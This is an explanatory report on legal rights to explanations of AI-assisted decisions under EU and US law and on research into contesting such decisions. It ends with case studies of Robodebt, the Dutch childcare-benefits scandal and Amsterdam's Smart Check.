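The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions made by people. Under the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain to that person the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

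For a welfare claim, the explanation would include what the caseworker did with the network's score. If the caseworker had also relied on a letter from an employer, an explanation of the network alone would leave out a main element of the decision.

Annex III covers areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, including credit and public benefits. It leaves out most software that diagnoses patients, because the Act generally treats medical devices as high-risk under a different annex. A patient whose scan the software misread would therefore usually have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

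Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the CJEU's reasoning about the GDPR should also guide how courts interpret Article 86. BEUC wants official guidelines telling organisations to give explanations without waiting for a request, and to give reasons quickly if they refuse a request. The text of Article 86 does not include either requirement.

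Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, postponed most of the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The postponement does not cover Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, because the amended Article 113 postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. One reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared, according to the European Parliament's updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

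In practice, people probably cannot rely on Article 86 yet. It covers "high-risk" systems listed in Annex III, but Article 6(2), which classifies them as high-risk, has been postponed. Even if the list itself is already law, it does not show which systems are high-risk, because Article 6 also exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk.

The amended Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. It exempts operators from the Act for high-risk systems put on the market or into use before the date the postponed rules apply, unless the system's design changes significantly after that date. That includes every high-risk system in use today. Read literally, the exemption covers the whole Act except its bans on certain uses of AI, so it also covers Article 86.

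A claimant could argue that this exemption was meant only to spare companies from redesigning or recertifying existing products. The regulation's introduction supports that argument, since it describes the exemption as giving providers more time and discusses unchanged designs and certification. Unless a court accepts the argument, someone refused credit today has a stronger claim under the GDPR. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

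The Act also requires companies to make high-risk systems transparent enough for their users to interpret the outputs. Staff who oversee a system must be able to recognise their own tendency to rely on it too much. Organisations that use an Annex III system to make or support decisions about people will have to tell those people. All these duties have been postponed, so even someone who could use Article 86 today might not know that a system was involved in the decision.

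### Reasons for refusing credit

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) gives borrowers a more specific right to an explanation. Its rules apply from 20 November 2026 through each country's laws. If a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether someone can repay, the borrower can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The borrower can also give their view and ask the lender to review the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the directive also covers decisions that are not based solely on automated processing.

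In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses a credit application to give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

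The commentary accepts more than one way of choosing those reasons. For a points score, a lender may compare the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants. An invented example shows how this choice can change the main reason:

| | Income | Payment history |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant's points | 20 | 15 |
| Average for applicants who just passed | 25 | 30 |
| Applicant's shortfall | 5 | 15 |
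| Average for all applicants | 35 | 25 |
| Applicant's shortfall | 15 | 10 |

The main reason is payment history in the first comparison and income in the second. Both are correct because they answer different questions, as with the different baselines for the benefits claimant. For a score that adds up points, the shortfalls from the average of all applicants are the same size as the SHAP values. Regulation B therefore allowed a form of feature attribution long before SHAP existed.

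This method is harder to apply when a model does not give each factor its own points. The finance institute SAFE warns in its White Paper 116 that credit scoring may increasingly rely on correlations among hundreds of interacting variables. A list of four factors could then leave out the combination that led to the refusal. A lender could still produce the list with SHAP, but would have to check that it accurately described what the model had used.

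In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency responsible for Regulation B, warned lenders that using a complex algorithm does not excuse them from giving accurate reasons. It noted that post-hoc explanations are approximations whose accuracy lenders must be able to check. The agency withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B. That November it proposed changes to Regulation B's provisions on discrimination and lending programmes for particular groups, but not to the rules on refusal notices.

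Regulation B requires lenders to give the reasons for a refusal, but not advice on how to get a different decision, so even an accurate notice may not help an applicant improve their chances. A notice can list "length of residence" without stating that it was too short, because the commentary does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against someone.

### When a doctor can review the basis

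In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

Listing the most important inputs is unlikely to be enough of an explanation. FDA guidance from 2022 recommends a plain-language description of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, what data they used, and which patient information led to its recommendation. SHAP values could help identify that patient information, but they do not provide medical evidence for the recommendation.

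The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, however well it explains its results. The 2022 guidance also excluded software for urgent decisions, partly because people under time pressure are more likely to accept its advice without considering other information. The guidance might have excluded even MYCIN, despite its readable rules, because meningitis needs urgent treatment.

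Software that does not qualify for the exemption can still reach hospitals if its maker meets the FDA's requirements for medical devices, which may include evidence that it is safe and works as intended. IDx-DR, the program that screens for diabetic eye disease, took this route. An opaque system can therefore enter the American market on evidence from testing, even if doctors cannot review its reasoning.

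In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance for software that gives only one recommendation when only one is medically appropriate. The agency said it generally would not enforce the device requirements for such software if it met the other conditions. The independent-review condition remained because it is in the statute.

### Matching methods to legal duties

These duties differ in how much a post-hoc explanation could contribute:

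| Rule | Who receives the explanation | What it must cover | What a post-hoc explanation could provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | Person affected | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | Part of it, especially through counterfactuals |
| AI Act Article 86 | Person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Part of it, but not what staff did |
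| Consumer Credit Directive | Borrower | The assessment, including the logic of the processing and its effects | Part of it, but not how the lender used the result |
| US Regulation B | Refused applicant | The specific main reasons for the refusal | The list of reasons, if accurate |
| US test for clinical software | Health professional | The basis for a recommendation | Little without medical evidence |

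None of these rules requires an organisation to give the affected person the whole model. The GDPR comes closest to requiring an account of how the model works, while Article 86 of the AI Act and Regulation B focus on the decision. A readable model would make it easier to write an accurate explanation under any of them, but the organisation would still have to describe what its staff did or provide the medical evidence for a recommendation.

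*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) compared the requirements for explanations in data protection, product safety, liability and the duties of people who manage others' interests, mainly under European and German law. Each field required explanations with different properties. The researchers concluded that existing methods did not fully meet these requirements, particularly in how correctly they described a model and how well they expressed confidence in its outputs.

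*The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked legal scholars to judge explanations produced by current methods, and could not identify one that complied with the GDPR. The scholars' views ranged from sceptical to optimistic, and some had gaps in their technical knowledge. This is evidence that lawyers disagree about compliance, but it does not show that every explanation would fail in court.

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) tries to make such judgements more systematic. It translates the AI Act's provisions into requirements for faithfulness, robustness and complexity, marks each as mandatory, desirable or unspecified, and ranks explanation methods against them. The ranking could help a company choose a method, but not check the explanation the company gives to a particular applicant.

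Some critics think the problem goes beyond accuracy. *An Uninterpretable Right* argues that legal explanations are supposed to give causes and justify a decision, which most machine-learning systems cannot do meaningfully. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) compares technical explanations with the purposes that giving reasons serves in law, and concludes that the gap between them casts doubt on how useful the explanations are to the people affected.

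This criticism is strongest when a person expects the explanation to justify the decision, which even the benefits office's four-row table cannot do. But the CJEU required an account of the procedure and principles applied, without requiring a justification for every weight. The office could therefore comply with Article 15(1)(h) even if its reason for the decision was poor.

The organisation also chooses what to explain, and its interests may conflict with those of the person it has refused. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that post-hoc explanations are therefore unsuitable for accountability in such disputes. A lender could choose a baseline that makes income the main reason instead of payment history, or mention only the counterfactual that is hardest to dispute. Under the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, an authority or court can demand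 the information behind that choice if the lender claims the information is secret. But an applicant who sees only the letter may have no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

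## Whether explanations let people contest a decision

Someone refused a loan can accept the decision and ask what to change before applying again (recourse), or argue that the decision was wrong and try to have it reversed (contestability). These often require different facts. For example, a job applicant who learns that the employer would have interviewed them if they were white has strong grounds for a complaint, even though they cannot change their race before applying again.

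Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactual explanations would help with both. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that counterfactuals and other common explanations can rarely show that a particular decision was wrong.

### Three meanings of a correct decision

Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the aims of the institution that made it. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so they distinguish three decisions about each applicant:

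- The normatively correct decision matches the truth. The bank approves the loan if the applicant would in fact repay it.
- The epistemically correct decision is the best one given the applicant's true data, x. The bank approves if the real probability of repayment, p(x), is above its chosen threshold, τ.
- The actual decision relies on the model's estimate of that probability and on the data the bank has recorded, either of which may be wrong.

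Suppose an applicant has a 70% chance of repaying a loan and the bank's threshold for lending is 50%, but the model estimates 45% and the bank refuses. The refusal is epistemically incorrect. If the applicant would have lost their job and defaulted, the refusal is still normatively correct, but only by luck.

From these definitions, Freiesleben and colleagues derive four levels of challenge, with the strongest first:

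| Level | What the applicant can show |
|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision does not match the truth |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision does not follow from the applicant's true data and the bank's threshold |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about the applicant or someone with similar data |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for the applicant or someone similar, though every decision may be right |

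Only the first two justify reversing a decision. The others are weak grounds because almost every model makes mistakes somewhere.

### A refusal that a larger request would reverse

For their loan example, Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit records. The tree rejected an applicant for a loan of 1,344 marks but would have approved the same person for 1,382. This looks absurd because almost identical requests should get the same answer, and asking for more should not help.

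Suppose that intuition is right, the threshold is 50%, and the applicant's real chance of repaying is the same for both amounts:

| Real chance of repaying | Refusal at 1,344 marks | Approval at 1,382 marks |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | wrong | right |
| 40% | right | wrong |

The counterfactual proves that one of the two decisions is wrong, but not which one. The bank could fix the inconsistency by refusing both requests, which would not help the applicant.

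The researchers picked an extreme case. They let the tree grow until it overfitted its training data, then chose the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual. The tree was right for 68% of test cases, while approving every applicant would have been right for 70%. The example shows that such a conflict can happen, but not how often.

LIME gives even weaker grounds for contesting the decision. In its explanation, asking for more money raised this applicant's chance of approval, which again conflicts with common sense. But a model can get the direction of an effect wrong and still make the right decisions. Suppose that, as income rises over some range, the real chance of repayment rises from 55% to 65% while the model's estimate falls from 90% to 70%. Both stay above 50%, so the model correctly approves everyone in that range.

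Freiesleben and colleagues also examined Anchors, a method that looks for conditions under which the model makes the same decision in nearly all similar cases. An anchor might show that the model refuses applicants who have a certain kind of current account and want a loan for more than 31 months. A loan officer might believe that such applicants should get the loan if they have enough savings. The paper concludes that this conflict, too, reveals only that there is an error somewhere among similar cases.

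That conclusion seems too strong, because the human rule in the supporting counterexample does not cover the person whose decision is in question. If a rule that really justifies approval covers the applicant, refusing them is epistemically incorrect by definition. It is hard to prove that the rule is sound, because large debts might outweigh the savings. The anchor also adds little to this argument, since the applicant needs only the rule and the refusal.

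### Three kinds of evidence for a reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three better grounds for reversing a decision, each requiring a different kind of access:

| Evidence | What the institution would have to provide |
|---|---|
| Equally good models disagree about the person | The results of many models trained by the same process |
| The institution used incorrect data | The person's record, and a chance to run the model on corrected data |
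| The institution overlooked a decisive fact | A way to submit new evidence, and someone to consider it |

The first relies on the Rashomon set, the set of models that perform about equally well on a task. Suppose a bank trains 100 equally good models, and 70 would refuse an applicant while 30 would approve. Either the 70 or the 30 are wrong about this person, so a model picked at random from the 100 has at least a 30% chance of being wrong.

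This lower limit can never exceed 50%, so it cannot show that a decision is more likely wrong than right. It also describes the process before the bank picks a model, so once the applicant has been refused, the 30% is not the probability that the refusal was a mistake. If refusing was correct, all 70 models that refused were right. The split does show that the outcome depended partly on chance, which is a good reason for a person to review the case but not a strong one for reversing the decision automatically.

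Agreement among the models would not prove the decision right either, because a hundred models trained on the same pneumonia records might all wrongly rate asthmatic patients as low-risk.

Incorrect data is a much stronger ground for contesting a decision. Suppose a claimant at the benefits office proves that the second employer on their record is really the employer of somebody else with the same name. The office runs the network again, and the score falls from 70 to 30, below the threshold of 50. The formal argument assumes that the model decides correctly when it has correct data, which may be false. But an office that relies on the model can hardly ignore the new result for that reason. The claimant needs to see the record and get it corrected, but doesn't need to understand the network.

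The third ground for contesting a decision is facts the model never considered. For example, a student accused of cheating on an essay could produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that using more information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the probabilities are accurate. This claim about the number of errors holds when the decision threshold is 50% but can fail at other thresholds.

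Suppose a bank lends only to people with more than an 80% chance of repaying, and 200 applicants each appear to have an 85% chance. It approves them all, and 30 default. If the bank had known that 100 of them had a 75% chance and the other 100 had a 95% chance, it would have approved only the second group. It would then have made 80 wrong decisions instead of 30, refusing 75 people who would have repaid and approving five who would default.

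The bank is still better off by its own standards. An 80% threshold makes sense if a default costs four times as much as turning away a good customer, and on that scale the cost of the bank's mistakes falls from 120 to 95. So considering new facts is sensible, but it does not guarantee fewer wrongly refused applicants. Applicants will also tend to submit only the facts that help them, and the bank has no model for weighing handwritten notes or an employer's letter, so someone has to use judgement.

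All three grounds concern whether an institution meets its own aims. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside objections to the aims themselves, such as that a threshold is too strict or that a target reflects past discrimination. They also assume that a bank wants to find its mistakes, though they acknowledge that this is not so in many disputes.

### Letting people choose the counterfactuals

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, apply a lower standard, asking whether an explanation gives someone enough evidence to demand a review, not enough to win it. The applicant who would have got the loan by asking for 38 more marks probably has enough evidence for that. The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to, although Huang and Grote are also pessimistic about counterfactuals as institutions now provide them.

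Counterfactuals work best for direct discrimination. If changing only an applicant's race would have changed the result, the applicant can object without showing that they deserved the job. But a model might favour white men without favouring either white people or men in general, so checking for discrimination also requires testing combinations of characteristics. Three characteristics with one alternative value each give seven counterfactuals to check, and ten give 1,023. The test also fails if the model has no input for race but uses something closely related to it, such as a postcode.

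Counterfactuals are less helpful when a pattern that usually holds does not fit one person. Huang and Grote imagine a model that rates a man as likely to develop chronic fatigue because he is vegan, since vegan diets can lead to iron deficiency. But the man has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual about his diet gives him good grounds to object, but he needs to know enough medicine to recognise them.

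They think counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in the data. A mortgage applicant might learn that she would have qualified with a lower debt-to-income ratio, and notice that her real ratio is already low enough. But she might equally receive a counterfactual about another factor, which would not reveal the error. It would be easier to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

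An institution could choose a counterfactual that hides its mistakes, so Huang and Grote propose letting the person query the model several times, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the subject. In the benefits office, a claimant who suspected age discrimination could enter a different age, see that the score stayed the same, and then test whether the second employer affected it.

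This costs more than sending a letter because the office would have to pay the case workers. People could also use the answers to copy the model or game it. Eight questions would be enough to reconstruct the whole benefits network, since it has only three yes-or-no inputs. Huang and Grote therefore accept a limit on the number of questions, though this makes people more likely to miss the question that matters.

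They also assume that the software makes the decision alone. With decision support, a claimant would also have to find out what the caseworker did with the score, and the decision could be right even if the model was wrong.

### Whether people notice a bad decision

People can use an explanation to challenge a decision only if they can recognise a fault. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, tested this for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. They asked 8,860 adults to imagine being each of five loan applicants and to accept or challenge the decision each applicant received, and paid them for correct answers. Three of the five decisions were wrongful refusals, and the other two were right.

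One group saw all the data available to the algorithm, without learning how it used them. Another saw which inputs it used, how important they were and whether they helped or hurt. A third saw most of this information together, and a fourth also saw the exact rule behind the decision. The table gives the share of the first group who challenged each wrongful refusal, and the difference in percentage points for two of the others:

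| Reason the refusal was wrong | Data only | Inputs and importance | Combined information and exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect data about the applicant | 92% | +2 | 0 |
| Algorithm relied on a single input | 77% | −6 | −18 |
| Algorithm ignored a relevant input | 51% | −11 | −20 |

In the last case, the applicant earned £280,000 a year, which the algorithm had not taken into account. People who saw the exact rule were the least likely to object, yet they were more confident than the first group that they could challenge a wrong decision. Belton and colleagues suggest that seeing the rule led people to check whether the algorithm had followed it, not whether the rule made sense. The visible weights in the apartment-price experiments may have had a similar effect.

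Every group received some kind of explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations are better than none. The applicants were also fictional, and someone who is refused a real loan has more reason to question the rule. Still, incorrect data was by far the easiest fault to spot in every group, which supports giving people their records first.

### When an explanation discourages an appeal

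Explanations can also affect whether people want to appeal. In interviews reported in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), one American participant said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." Another pointed out that an explanation might show there was no reason to appeal.

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin tested how explanations affect people's intention to appeal court decisions. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, published in November 2026, they asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a court case decided with help from AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. On a seven-point scale, the average intention to appeal was 5.26 in the group without an explanation, 4.46 in the group told how the AI worked and 4.33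 in the group told how it had reached its recommendation. Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60.

A fall in appeals could be good or bad, depending on who stops appealing. Suppose 100 people lose their cases and 20 of those rulings are wrong:

| | Appeals against the 20 wrong rulings | Appeals against the 80 right rulings | Total appeals |
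|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Explanation helps people judge the ruling | 16 | 19 | 35 |
| Explanation only reassures them | 7 | 28 | 35 |

The total falls by the same amount in the last two rows. In the second-to-last row, the court corrects more of its mistakes and hears fewer hopeless appeals, while in the last row it corrects fewer mistakes but looks more trustworthy. The Dublin results do not separate right rulings from wrong ones, so they are consistent with either row.

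One finding suggests that explanations reassure people. A sense of being treated with respect accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Respect has its own value, but a court could show it just as well when explaining a wrong decision. The effect also occurs with human judges. Ansems, Van den Bos and Mak (2023) found that people who experienced a fair procedure trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest the ruling. In earlier experiments on AI judges, *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, found that a hearing and a more interpretable decision each narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between AI and human judges.

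Whether people say they would appeal an imaginary ruling is also a weak guide to whether they would appeal a real one, when appealing costs money and the loss is their own. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how AI-assisted processes in UK justice settings had affected the people whose cases went through them. To test whether its explanations help, a court could have independent judges review a random sample of cases, including ones nobody appealed, and check whether people with wrong rulings had appealed more often than people with correct ones.

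### Robodebt

Leonelli argues that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging only an approximation, whereas a readable structure lets them challenge a specific step in the reasoning. Australia's Robodebt scheme had a readable rule, but stopping the scheme still took more than three years.

From 2016, the scheme compared the income that welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. If the two did not match, the person had to explain the difference, often with payslips from years earlier. If they could not, the scheme spread the yearly income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the other half. Averaging made it look as if they had earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hidden it while on benefits.

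Although the letters people received did not clearly explain this calculation, journalists, welfare groups and people with false debts had publicly described what was wrong with it by early 2017. Many people got their debts reduced or cancelled by producing payslips, the kind of correction Freiesleben and colleagues recommend. But correcting one person's data left the rule in place for everyone else, including people who no longer had their payslips or who paid because they assumed the government was right.

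Government lawyers advised in 2014 that the law did not allow debts based on averaging. From 2017, some members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled the same way. The tribunal did not publish those rulings, and the government neither appealed against them nor stopped the scheme. When one woman took her debt to the Federal Court, the government cancelled it before the judges could rule on the method. In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. By then it had wrongly claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people under the scheme.

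A better explanation in the letters would have helped more people object. But the government could have prevented the scheme by following its own lawyers' advice. Publishing the tribunal's rulings, and requiring the government to appeal them or comply, would probably have stopped it in 2017.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay far more than they owed. Part of the cause was a learned risk model that scored childcare-benefit claims to select which ones officials should check. For several years, one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Parents did not know their scores, and Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who reviewed high-scoring claims could not see why the scores were high.

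A counterfactual explanation could have exposed the use of nationality, which was a direct input, but it would not have exposed the harsh rule that did much of the damage. Parents who could not prove they had paid their own small share of the childcare costs often had to repay the whole year's benefit. Officials could state that rule in a sentence, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019. A parent who challenged the data or the model could still lose because the rule itself was unjust.

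Some parents were also targeted without the model's involvement, because a fraud team was investigating their childcare agency. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, fought for one such group from 2014, and the national ombudsman criticised the tax office's treatment of them in 2017. That year a legal adviser inside the tax office wrote that it had acted wrongly and should compensate them, but her managers did not do so. Parents who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text. Journalists and two persistent members of parliament eventually exposed the affair, and the government resigned in January 2021.

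Publishing the model's inputs would have revealed earlier that it used nationality. But the ruinous repayments would have ended only if the tax office had acted on its own adviser's memo or the courts had required repayments in proportion to the mistake.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid both problems with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for further investigation. The city chose an explainable boosting machine with 15 inputs, left out nationality and gender, and paid for outside checks. Its staff could read a curve showing how each input affected the model's score, and the city later gave journalists access to the model and its results.

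The first version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. Developers found this by comparing error rates between groups, as ProPublica had with COMPAS, and reweighted the training data to reduce the bias. In a live pilot in 2023, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding problem applications. The city abandoned the model later that year.

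The curves alone could not show these disparities, because the model had no input for nationality or gender. An applicant could not have found them with a counterfactual either. Someone had to record those characteristics separately and compare results across many people.

Officials responded differently to a fault in Smart Check than they did in Robodebt and at the Dutch tax office. Amsterdam had decided in advance to test for bias, ran the pilot for a few months, and stopped when the results were poor. It could have stopped sooner, since the city's Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, had opposed the project before the pilot began, but the council could only advise.
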